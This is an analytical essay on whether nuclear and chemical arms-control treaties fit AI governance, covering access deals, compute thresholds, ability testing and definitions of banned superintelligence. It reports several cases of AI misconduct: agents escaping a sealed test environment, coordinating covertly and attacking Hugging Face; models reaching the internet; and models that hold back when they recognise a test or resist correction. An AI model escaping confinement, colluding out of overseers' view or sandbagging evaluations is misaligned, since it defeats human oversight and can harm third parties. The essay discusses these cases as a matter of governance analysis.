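Other proposals from the same month are more modest. *Advancing human control of military AI*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, offers an American and a Chinese perspective on acceptable uses of AI in national security. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report, covers recommendations by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Jiang wants a military hotline for AI incidents and red lines to prevent AI from attacking nuclear command systems or deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons. Sisson wants only humans to be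 able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. These ideas are closer to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis than to nuclear safeguards. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed them.

The official talks are at a similar stage. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements have no verification or enforcement, and classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce the risk of misunderstanding.

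### Certifying countries and controlling trade

Another version offers access to trade instead of aid. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or individual AI projects. To be certified, a country would need national rules and regulators that met the international standard.

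The certificate would have commercial value because certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI in uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to uncertified countries. If Brazil lost its certificate, a Brazilian software company might lose its European customers even if its own product was safe. The company would have a reason to press the government to improve the national rules. Countries could also be required to impose these trade restrictions as a condition of certification, so each new member would make it more expensive for others to stay outside.

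Aviation already works somewhat like this. When the American aviation regulator finds that a country supervises its airlines poorly, those airlines cannot open new routes to the United States. This system does not require a ban on any kind of aircraft. Certification of AI would not require a forbidden tier either, though the member states could write prohibitions into the standard.

The United States briefly had a rule that sorted countries into three groups for chip sales (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Close allies faced almost no restrictions, and countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could not buy the chips at all. Most of the world was in a middle group that faced limits on quantity. A government in that group could raise its limit by reaching an agreement with Washington on export controls and security. In May 2025, days before the rule was due to take effect, the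 Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. Washington alone decided which group a country belonged to, whereas under certification an international body would judge every applicant by the same standard.

American policy advice has since treated access mainly as a way to win customers. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that the government support access to useful AI applications, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing capacity. The IAEA's fuel reserve in Kazakhstan has a similar purpose.

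The table sets out the terms of each plan.

| Plan | What countries receive | What they accept | Who inspects | What is banned outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms for Peace, through the IAEA | Nuclear material, equipment and training | Peaceful use and inspection of what they receive | IAEA | Military use of the aid |
| Chips for Peace | Frontier chips and software, and a choice of aid | Safety rules, monitoring of large computing users, export controls | National regulators, checked by international experts and other members | Nothing for members in advance |
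| OpenAI's 2023 authority | Nothing specified | Audits and safety tests above a threshold | International authority | Nothing |
| The "Demis plan", as Altman described it | Models from a shared organisation | Laboratories merge or work through that organisation | Not specified | Not specified |
| Certification | Trade in AI products and chips | National rules that meet the standard, and limits on trade with outsiders | International AI Organization | Nothing, unless the standard adds it |

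### What holds countries to the bargain

A ban relies on governments believing that what it forbids is dangerous, or fearing punishment if they build it. An access agreement can work on governments that doubt the danger, because they lose something they value if they cheat. Some benefits are much easier to withdraw than others. A company can cut off a foreign customer's access to a model on its servers within a day. Chips already delivered keep working, although their owner cannot replace them with newer ones. Nobody can take back copied model weights or a safety method that engineers have learned. O'Keefe warns that a country could leave the agreement and keep the chips and weights it had received, and he thinks the plan may depend on preventing this.

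Suppliers would therefore be safest renting AI to other countries and transferring as little of it as possible. This arrangement is also the most likely to disappoint the recipients, many of whom want technology that a foreign government cannot switch off.

The more a country would gain by cheating, the less the offer of access will restrain it. Suppose access is worth $2 billion a year to a country, and secretly breaking the rules would bring it a one-time gain of $5 billion. If inspectors were certain to catch it, a two-year exclusion would not deter it, because the country would lose only $4 billion, but a three-year exclusion would cost it $6 billion and make cheating a net loss. If inspectors had only an even chance of catching it, the exclusion would have to last more than five years.

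This calculation works for ordinary breaches, such as skipping an expensive test, but not for a government that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage over every rival, because no supply of chips is worth as much. MIRI's objection to licensing, that nobody can show a superintelligence to be safe, also applies to inspection. O'Keefe and OpenAI's founders partly accept this objection. O'Keefe writes that nobody yet knows how to solve all AI safety problems, and OpenAI's founders called the safety of superintelligence an open research question. The inspectors they propose could check computing records and test for known dangers, but they would have no reliable standard for judging whether the most powerful systems are safe.

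The threat of losing access also does little to restrain the countries that supply it. No other member could cut the United States off from American chips and models, although its allies control the factories and machines that make the chips. O'Keefe writes that China would seriously weaken the agreement if it built an independent chip industry and stayed outside. He also notes that governments may go easy on their own leading companies or build frontier systems themselves, and that it may be harder to get them to regulate their own projects than private firms.

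## The case that neither treaty fits AI

People who want to ban superintelligence and people who want to share AI in return for inspection both assume that the older treaties broadly worked, and that AI has enough in common with nuclear or chemical weapons for similar rules to work. Other writers doubt one or both assumptions. Several are nuclear specialists, who hardly mention the CWC.

Their essays claim that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that nobody can count its components the way inspectors count plutonium, that private companies build it, and that the nuclear treaties have achieved less than their admirers think. A reader could accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and the claims do not all count against the same proposals.

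### A technology with many uses

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, argue that AI is not a weapon and that governments should not regulate it like one. They write that nuclear technology matters in world politics mainly because of the bomb, and that nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy. AI, by contrast, has uses in almost every industry, and they expect even armies to use it mostly for jobs such as helping officers make decisions.

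They accept that AI might help an unskilled person make a biological or nuclear weapon, but in June 2025 they were unsure whether that danger was real. They add that more physics PhDs would also make it easier for a country to build a bomb, and governments do not regulate degrees as they do weapons. This comparison is weak because a degree takes years and trains one person, while a company can offer the same model to millions of people at once.

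Their argument about strategic value is stronger. A country's first nuclear weapon transforms its position at once, even if the design is decades old. The fear that Iran would get one led Israel and the United States to bomb its plants at Natanz and Fordow in June 2025. Horowitz and Kahn think AI is more like engines or electricity, where better versions are worth more but merely having the technology does not transform a country's position. If they are right, a tiered ban has no obvious place to put its top tier. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, makes the related argument that equating AI with nuclear attack invites the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous, and suggests nuclear winter as a comparison instead.

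Horowitz and Kahn allow one exception, superintelligence, which might give its builder a lasting lead and so be a sudden change like getting the bomb. But they call the concept ambiguous and unproven and don't discuss it further. That leaves much of MIRI's case unanswered, because MIRI wants to forbid superintelligence while keeping most existing AI in use. Horowitz and Kahn's argument works better against anyone who treats today's models as nuclear material.

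### Chips, uranium and copied models

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that nuclear controls work because suppliers can keep plutonium and enriched uranium from other countries. They think AI has no equivalent. Chips come closest, since so few companies can make the best ones, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's advanced chips into China despite American export controls. Chinese companies also have strong commercial reasons to learn to make their own chips, and developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware. In their view, export controls give the country that imposes them a temporary advantage, which its government must then decide how to use.

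Freely available models make the problem worse. If a free model a year behind the best can run a country's business software, analyse its intelligence and guide its drones, that country has little reason to stockpile restricted chips, and suppliers have little to threaten it with. This would weaken a ban that relies on controlling chips. It would weaken the offer of access just as much, because few governments would accept inspections to get something they could download.

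Two parts of this argument need correcting. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which fits the Nuclear Suppliers Group much better than the IAEA. The agency's inspectors spend much of their time in countries that already have the material, such as Japan. Horowitz and Kahn write as though nuclear powers control rare minerals, but uranium ore is fairly common and plutonium comes from reactors. The hard part is building and running the plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, so the comparison with chip factories is closer than they allow.

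In September 2026, two other critics made a similar point about counting in *Foreign Affairs*. In Minval Politika's Russian translation, they write that governments can track nuclear materials far better than the components of AI. According to Digi24's Romanian summary, *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, this is because people can easily copy, transfer and adapt models.

### Companies instead of governments

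Governments designed and built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, private companies build most AI, have strong commercial motives, and move faster than governments can regulate. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, had also objected to the nuclear comparison, partly because of private groups' role in developing AI.

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the chief executives who decide alone whether to release a powerful AI model. Gibbons thinks the comparison is useful insofar as it warns against giving one person so much responsibility. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas a chief executive answers to investors. Gibbons also quotes the remark in *Foreign Affairs*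 that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful AI model.

Gibbons also compares AI with what the Pentagon calls surety, the effort to keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Armies guard warheads and design them so that nobody can use one without permission, while AI companies make money by distributing their product quickly and widely. The companies have sometimes held back, as when Anthropic first shared Mythos 5 only with trusted users to let them fix security weaknesses, but she calls such steps modest.

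Gibbons's main example of how hard surety would be for AI is the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had given its agents (AI systems that act on their own) a task in a supposedly sealed test environment. The agents set up an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided themselves into teams. Then they found a weakness that let them reach the internet. Stored warheads do not act on their own, so Gibbons concludes that nuclear weapons look much easier to control.

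She also objects when people use the nuclear comparison to call for a race rather than an inspectorate. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, to race for advanced AI. The following year the American energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

The objections about private firms and AI's many uses apply less to the CWC than to the NPT, because chemistry is also used across most of industry and private companies do most of it. The critics' objections to an "IAEA for AI" therefore do not show that a treaty more like the CWC would fail.

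### How well the nuclear system worked

In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Only nine have them today. The *Foreign Affairs* essay attributes this more to superpower pressure and cost than to the NPT, though the treaty's admirers often credit it.

South Korea and Taiwan gave up early nuclear weapons programmes because the United States threatened to withdraw military support and offered protection and trade if they complied. Libya gave in to long American and British pressure, and Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. Sweden and Switzerland decided that a bomb would cost too much. Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies, and South Africa built six warheads, then dismantled them as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined enough to withstand the pressure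 and got the bomb. Even China and France, which the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, did not join it until 1992.

This history gives the treaty too little credit in some cases. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975, while Washington was pressing it to stop its nuclear weapons programme, so the treaty gave the Americans something definite to ask for and gave inspectors a right to check the result. The essay also overstates what force achieved in Iraq. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq then ran the secret programme whose discovery ten years later exposed the weakness of ordinary safeguards.

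The essay also argues that arms talks and hotlines may not fully explain why no one has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American commanders planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing how large the Soviet nuclear force there was. A Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, American fighters carrying nuclear weapons escorted it home. These near misses are good evidence that luck played a part. But they involved the superpowers' own arsenals, which the NPT has never limited, so they are a stronger argument against copying Cold War deterrence than against copying the treaty's safeguards.

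AI also has had no event like the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which the essay treats as the political starting point of nuclear control because they turned fear into a demand for action. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have recently disclosed that models got out of test environments and onto the internet. The incidents alarmed officials in Washington, but they caused no large-scale harm and are remote from most people's lives. The two writers doubt that such events can sustain public pressure for oversight, and add that the world cannot wait for a disaster. Even after Hiroshima, agreement came slowly. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, and the NPT did not open for signature until 23 years after the bombing.

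### What the critics would do instead

Horowitz and Kahn would rely on existing institutions. Governments already have rules for most areas where companies might use AI, from consumer products to bank loans and weapons testing, and could update them. For international work, they point to bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, and the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates the use of radio frequencies. They also suggest the US Food and Drug Administration and the UN's Law of the Sea treaty as models. They argue that working on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from these more practical efforts.

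Under this approach, a banking regulator could check an AI system that decides on loans much as it checks any other method of lending, without measuring how intelligent the system was. Who would be responsible is less clear when there is no product yet, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The FDA is also a strange model for people who want to avoid strict controls, because its approval of new drugs is a form of licensing.

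Gibbons wants binding rules for every company, since "corporate goodwill is not a sound policy option". In the near term, she would require companies to secure their test environments better. She thinks protecting the public may also require delaying the release of more capable models and strictly limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. ControlAI's proposed regulator would also restrict self-improvement, so someone can reject the nuclear comparison and still support strict regulation.

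In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda, who work on nuclear policy, argue for starting with domestic governance of AI. They think it is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. The CWC partly supports this view, since it could not apply to private laboratories without national laws. But domestic rules do not help a government whose main fear is a laboratory in another country, and much of MIRI's case for a treaty rests on that fear.

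The *Foreign Affairs* article treats history as a useful place to start, but argues that AI is unlike any earlier technology and will therefore need new rules.

### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

Sophia Hatz, of Uppsala University in Sweden, reviewed what researchers had learned from the nuclear comparison. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language work on AI risks or governance that drew explicitly on nuclear history or policy, then followed up the reference lists. She excluded works that did not examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses such as autonomous weapons, which left 43 works. Her criteria probably favoured people who had found the history useful, because a short essay that simply rejected the comparison would not have qualified.

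Some of these researchers study the 1930s and 1940s, when the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep their work on nuclear fission secret, with limited success at best. Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy. He infers that a leading AI laboratory could not rely on secrecy to gain time for last-minute safety work, because rivals would stay close behind.

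Others borrow ideas about strategy. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the threat that a nuclear attack would also destroy the attacker, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Each power would know that others could attack its AI infrastructure if it tried to dominate them with superintelligence. A newer group of studies draws on domestic nuclear safety rules, under which operators may have to show in advance that risks stay below a set limit, carry insurance, and report accidents.

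Proposals for international AI institutions often use the IAEA as a model, but Hatz found that most studies that discuss it also stress its limits. They cite its trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software, the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement about the danger. Many conclude that AI governance should not copy any single institution. The CWC appears in her review only in a list of arms control treaties that writers on military AI have used.

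Hatz also reports doubts about the method itself. Nuclear weapons have only one history, so nobody can know what would have happened under different policies, and the surviving records may be biased. One study she reviews, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that the NPT came about because the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. If so, the treaty's text may matter less than the political conditions that produced it.

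### Borrowing one part at a time

Hatz replies to the critics that the differences between AI and nuclear technology are reasons not to copy the whole nuclear system, but that the comparison is still useful. It gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry between great powers. They can also learn from nuclear plans that failed, and from working out why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. The comparison also makes radical ideas easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered the Baruch Plan.

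People can therefore take a single idea and leave the rest. *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, by the columnist Andreas Kluth, borrows only from Cold War strategy. It uses Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol, where neither would choose to start a fire but either might cause one by accident. Panda himself wrote a background paper on how nuclear lessons could apply to AI, for a meeting that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on. MIRI's draft also combines parts of different treaties, taking short-notice inspections from one and numerical limits from others.

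But Hatz's three uses only help people think. A rule borrowed from an older technology works only if AI resembles that technology in the ways the rule depends on. Accident reporting requires little resemblance, because companies can investigate failures in almost any machine. Counting chips as the IAEA counts plutonium requires chips to be hard to hide and replace, and Horowitz and Kahn deny that they are.

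A borrowed rule can also stop working when the rules around it change. MIRI's draft keeps the CWC's challenge inspections but gives the United States and China a veto over them, so they would do little to expose cheating by either country.

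## Can the forbidden AI be defined?

A tiered ban needs a definition of its top tier that governments can apply to real cases, and a careless definition can undo the ban. Before the First World War, European governments banned poison gas only in projectiles. In 1915 German troops at Ypres released chlorine from canisters, which the rule technically allowed. Lamberth and Scharre describe this loophole in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* and find that simple, complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. They doubt that "no AI" could be as clear as "no gas", because people disagree about what counts as AI.

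The CWC and the nuclear system define what they control in three ways: by purpose, by list, and by physical facts such as a nuclear explosion or an amount of plutonium. Each method has faced at least one hard test.

### Novichok and the limits of a list

Novichoks are nerve agents that Soviet scientists reportedly developed in secret and that were said to be more toxic than anything on Schedule 1. The OPCW's scientific advisers looked into the reports in 2011 but could not confirm them because the published chemical structures contradicted each other. The schedules therefore stayed the same.

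*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022), a study by a former OPCW official, traces the change to the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury on 4 March 2018. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement, and laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. In June the same substance killed a person in nearby Amesbury. The agent was not on any schedule, but its use still breached the ban under the general purpose criterion.

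The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* provides two ways to change the treaty. An ordinary amendment needs the votes of a majority of all the parties with none against, and then ratification by every party that voted for it. Changes to the schedules take a quicker route:

1. A party sends its proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate the consequences.
2. The OPCW's Executive Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend for or against it.
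3. The recommendation stands unless a party objects within the next 90 days.
4. If a party objects, the conference of all the parties decides at its next session, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus.
5. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the parties, unless they choose another period.

Even when nobody objects, the last two stages, of 90 and 180 days, take about nine months. The Novichok change took much longer. In April 2018 Russia and others suggested that the OPCW's staff draft a change, not fully realising that a member state had to propose it. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals on 16 October, and Russia proposed five groups of its own in November.

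The Council recommended the joint proposal in January 2019. In February it voted down the Russian package, largely because the OPCW's staff had found that one of the five groups did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia then objected to the recommendation and Burundi to the rejection of the Russian package, so both proposals went to the full conference. Russia dropped the disputed group, and on 27 November 2019 the parties adopted the rest of both proposals by consensus. The change took effect on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). That was almost 20 months after the joint proposal and 27 months after the Salisbury attack.

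The joint proposal was meant to cover variants that chemists might make later. It described each family by a common core with interchangeable side-chains of up to ten carbon atoms. Kelle estimates that these definitions cover about 300 billion possible molecules, even without counting ring-shaped side-chains. Russia's narrower version of the same two families covered seven. Russia complained that the wide families probably included substances of fairly low toxicity. Yet in August 2020, less than three months after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was on none of the schedules. Its structure combined features of several newly listed chemicals. Kelle concludes that "no list, no matter how long and sophisticated, will ever be complete".

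An AI treaty that forbade only named models or training methods would have the same problem sooner. At the low end of Barnett's estimate of algorithmic progress, training a model to a given level of ability would take about a sixth as much computation after 20 months, the time the Novichok change took. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues try to avoid such delays by giving few governments a say. The parties can change the training limits after the agreement takes effect, and the two-member Executive Council could act faster than 193 states, as long as Washington and Beijing agree.

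### Which purposes count

The general purpose criterion covered Novichok, but governments still argue about what counts as a permitted purpose. They have argued longest over law enforcement, which the CWC permits. In October 2002 Chechen gunmen took an audience hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in a mist of a drug that acts on the central nervous system, and 129 hostages died, according to an American government statement reported by LatestLY.

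Drugs of this type, such as the painkiller fentanyl, can be safe in a hospital, where staff control the dose. The OPCW's scientific advisers found that their margin of safety can be very low when sprayed into the air. The drug spreads unevenly, people react to it differently, and police need it to work quickly. The advisers also found that these drugs differ from tear gas, which causes temporary irritation.

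On 1 December 2021 the parties adopted OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), which declares that spraying these chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement as a purpose the treaty permits. The vote was 85 to 10, according to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. The American government said countries could no longer hide weapons work behind police work. Russia's envoy replied that the decision contradicted the treaty and did not name the chemicals it covered, TASS reported. He said there were about 10,000, with uses in farming and medicine.

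The complaint about names is weak, since the CWC's ban has never depended on a list. The other complaint is stronger, because the treaty permits law enforcement without excluding these drugs, and the majority narrowed that permission through an agreed interpretation rather than a formal amendment, which Russia could have blocked. The decision does not address other permitted uses of the drugs, and the majority told the scientific advisers to keep reviewing the subject because the understanding is based on current knowledge. The decision came 19 years after the siege, and ten states voted against it.

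Similar disputes would arise over AI. A laboratory might train a very capable model to study how such models deceive their users. If a treaty permitted safety research, governments would have to decide whether this was safety research or a banned project presented as such.

### India's "peaceful" explosion

The NPT's drafters chose a ban that applies regardless of purpose. Articles I and II forbid the transfer and manufacture of nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", so a non-nuclear state may not build a nuclear explosive even to dig a harbour. In the 1950s and 1960s, both superpowers explored using nuclear explosions for large engineering works. According to Kumar, an Indian analyst, American negotiators refused to treat such explosions as ordinary civilian nuclear energy because a peaceful device differed little from a weapon.

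Article V compensated non-nuclear states with a promise that the nuclear powers would share any benefits of peaceful explosions at a low price that excluded research costs. Under principles that the United States put forward in March 1967, which Shaker (2016) reproduces, the state carrying out the explosion would keep control of the device, and the customer would receive only the results. Brazil and India resisted giving up the right to make their own devices. India called the offer "atomic apartheid" and rejected the treaty, partly for this reason.

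Nobody ever used the IAEA's service for peaceful nuclear explosions. *Activities of the International Atomic Energy Agency Relevant to Article V* (1995) records one fact-finding mission, to Egypt's Qattara Depression in 1976, which led to no request. NPT parties noted in 1985 that nobody had yet demonstrated the benefits of such explosions.

On 18 May 1974 India set off a plutonium device and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. India was outside the NPT, so the treaty's ban on explosive devices did not bind it. But the plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied on condition that India use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only". Because that condition was a purpose rule, India could claim to have kept it. Canada disagreed and withdrew its support for India's nuclear energy programme.

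Abraham and Ramana write that there is technically no inherent difference between setting off a peaceful nuclear explosive and exploding a nuclear weapon. The Indian device was similar in design to the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, but simpler, according to Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion*. India's account of its motives may still have been partly sincere. Wilson Center's *The Imagined Arsenal* finds no sign that India was developing bombers or missiles to carry the device at the time, which suggests that the test had little immediate military use. Whatever India's leaders intended, the test showed that the country could detonate a nuclear bomb. India declared itself a nuclear-armed state after further tests in 1998.

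### Can purpose separate safe AI from dangerous AI?

A purpose rule for AI would work against deliberate harm. For example, it would prohibit a government from training a model of any size to design nerve agents. The rule would do much less against the danger that most worries Scher and colleagues, a catastrophe caused by a system that does things its makers never wanted. The companies trying to build superintelligence want to sell it or cure diseases with it, so they could honestly satisfy the rule and still cause the catastrophe.

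A purpose rule for AI could copy the CWC's test of whether the types and quantities of chemicals fit their purpose. This would catch crude cover stories, because inspectors could question a firm that wanted 10^26 FLOP to train a program for sorting invoices. But a plastics plant can use only so much hydrogen cyanide, whereas a company selling a general assistant can always say that its customers want a more capable one, so no amount of training would clearly exceed that purpose.

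A better reply is to make the attempt to build superintelligence the forbidden purpose, whatever the reason for it. Scher and colleagues note that many AI laboratories openly state the goal of surpassing humans at all cognitive tasks, so this rule would apply to existing companies. One precedent is the international ban on blinding lasers, which covers weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and sets no limit on a laser's power. Lamberth and Scharre report that it has worked so far. But an army that wants to measure distances has no need to design a weapon that blinds people, whereas an AI company could stop using the word "superintelligence" and carry on with the same training runs. The rule would make it hard to raise money or hire researchers for an openly declared project, but would do little about one that its developers called an assistant.

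The abilities that make a peaceful superintelligence useful also make it dangerous, as with India's device. If a system could design new medicines better than any human team, it could probably design new poisons too, so an inspector could not tell a peaceful system from a hostile one by measuring its abilities.

The comparison also fails because two AI systems with equal abilities might have different aims, whereas a nuclear explosive does the same thing no matter who sets it off. One system might accept correction and the other resist it. That difference would exist in the weights, but until someone can reliably read it there, a treaty would have to treat both systems alike, just as the NPT treats all nuclear explosives the same way. If researchers learned to verify an AI's aims, governments would have much less reason to ban a system for its abilities alone. But an owner could still use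 an obedient superintelligence as a weapon, so the military half of the problem would remain.

Article V also suggests that governments might offer a service in place of the forbidden object. A few trusted holders could run the most powerful systems and provide the results to others, much as companies now rent out AI from their own servers. The nuclear version failed largely because nobody needed the product, but people probably will need AI. India's complaint about who would hold the device would probably come up again.

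### Describing superintelligence in words

If purpose doesn't distinguish forbidden AI from permitted AI well enough, a treaty must describe the system or the work that produces it. The table compares the options, including purpose and lists.

| What marks the forbidden AI | Closest existing rule | When a developer would know | Who would settle a doubtful case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful purpose | CWC definition of a weapon | Before starting | Whoever judges the developer's intentions |
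| List of models or methods | CWC schedules | Before starting, if the list is up to date | The parties, by changing the list |
| Description of superintelligence | NPT ban on nuclear explosives | Perhaps only once the system exists | The parties, by judging where a project is heading |
| Amount of training computation | Quantities of nuclear material under safeguards | Before starting | Inspectors with access to computing records |
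| Abilities shown in tests | Toxicity as a criterion for the schedules | During or after training | The testers |
| Ruling by experts | OPCW staff's evaluation of new schedule entries | When the experts rule | The experts |

Scher and colleagues describe superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Taken literally, this definition would exclude a system that surpassed every scientist, programmer and general but was slightly worse than people at writing jokes. Changing "all" to "nearly all" would cover such a system, but people could then dispute how many tasks that means. "Substantially" has no agreed measure either.

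The larger problem is that nobody can check whether a system fits the description until it exists, and better wording would not solve that. If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, it would then be too late to enforce the ban. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can count plutonium long before a bomb explodes.

The description can still serve as a general rule behind more precise ones. Article II of the CWC covered Novichok agents before they were added to any list, and a ban on superintelligence could likewise cover a method of building it that nobody had thought of when the treaty was signed. Scher and colleagues also intend to stop AI progress earlier than their treaty's name suggests, before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research.

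The Salisbury case shows that such a general rule needs evidence that can be checked. Investigators could collect a sample and prove that it was a toxic chemical. If one government accused another of moving towards superintelligence, its evidence would be a forecast about an unfinished system, which the accused government could dispute with a different forecast. The rule would be much stronger if researchers in rival countries agreed in advance on the signs that a project was close to superintelligence.

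### Counting computation

A limit on training computation avoids such arguments because a developer can calculate before starting whether a model will exceed it. The best-known legal example is in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

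The European threshold sets a starting assumption about a model's risk, not a ban, and officials can overrule it in either direction. A developer whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model is an exception and does not pose that risk. The Commission may also place a model below the threshold in the same category, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and it can change the threshold as technology changes.

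Even a numerical limit on training compute needs rules about what to count. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP on its main training run and another 4 × 10^23 to have an older model write practice problems for the new one. The company is under a limit of 10^24 FLOP if only the main run counts, but over it if both count. The preamble to the EU AI Act resolves this by including the computation used to generate artificial training data and for later fine-tuning. Under a treaty without such a rule, companies would have an incentive to split up their work to stay below the limit.

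The main objection is that no particular quantity of computation is dangerous in itself. Ordinary products already exceed the limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. OpenAI's freely available gpt-oss-120B, for example, took about 5 × 10^24. About 30 models had passed the European threshold by 2025 without catastrophe. Neither figure accurately describes dangerous AI.

Scher and colleagues can reply that they deliberately chose a cautious limit, much as the nuclear system did with its 20 per cent line for enriched uranium. But physicists can judge how cautious that line is because they know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb takes, while nobody can yet judge how cautious a limit of 10^24 FLOP is. Researchers could narrow the uncertainty by tracking the most capable model anyone manages to train at each scale. If models trained with well under 10^24 FLOP began to do the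 research work of AI engineers, the limit would be too high.

### Testing abilities

A ban on dangerous abilities would target the danger itself. ControlAI's proposed list of such abilities includes breaking out of a confined environment, which the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did. The ban would therefore already have applied to a real system that few people would call a superintelligence. But whether a model escapes depends on the strength of the confinement as well as on the model, so the same system might fall under the ban in one laboratory but not in another.

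Tests can also miss an ability. Testers may not find the instructions or tools that bring it out, and a model that recognises a test might hold back. Failing a test is therefore much stronger evidence that a system is dangerous than passing is that it is safe.

Developers may also exceed an ability limit by accident. Lamberth and Scharre warn that rules are harder to keep when the parties can break them unintentionally. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. If a company unintentionally trained a forbidden model, its government would have to persuade a rival that it was an accident. A company is much less likely to exceed a FLOP limit by mistake.

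Advocates of testing can answer that inspectors could test saved copies during training, as MIRI's draft proposes, instead of waiting for the finished system. A developer could then stop at a warning level set well below the forbidden one. This depends on abilities growing gradually enough that tests of one copy show what the next might be able to do. Laboratories could check this by testing saved copies from past runs, predicting what the next copy could do, and publishing how often they were wrong. Even a good record would leave some doubt about systems far more capable than any in the sample.

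### Letting experts decide

Governments could appoint people to decide when AI has crossed a line instead of fixing the definition in advance. Forethought, a research organisation, published an unfinished sketch of such a scheme for the point when AI begins to speed up technological progress dramatically. A panel of leading experts would make the final decision, using technical benchmarks, figures on investment in AI and economic statistics as guidelines. The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier development for a month once the panel ruled that this point had been reached, and would hold an international convention to write treaties on the new problems.

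The sketch is for a short pause, but a ban could use the same mechanism. One political argument for it is that AI improves gradually, so governments have no obvious day to act, and a ruling would create one. A panel could also respond to a new kind of system at once, without waiting for the parties to rewrite a list.

A reader who commented on the sketch worried that the panel might declare the line crossed because AI had met some benchmark, even though progress was not exploding. The reader also thought everyone might wait for a dramatic moment that never came while dangers built up gradually. Forethought itself notes that the convention might begin too late if AI progress took off very fast.

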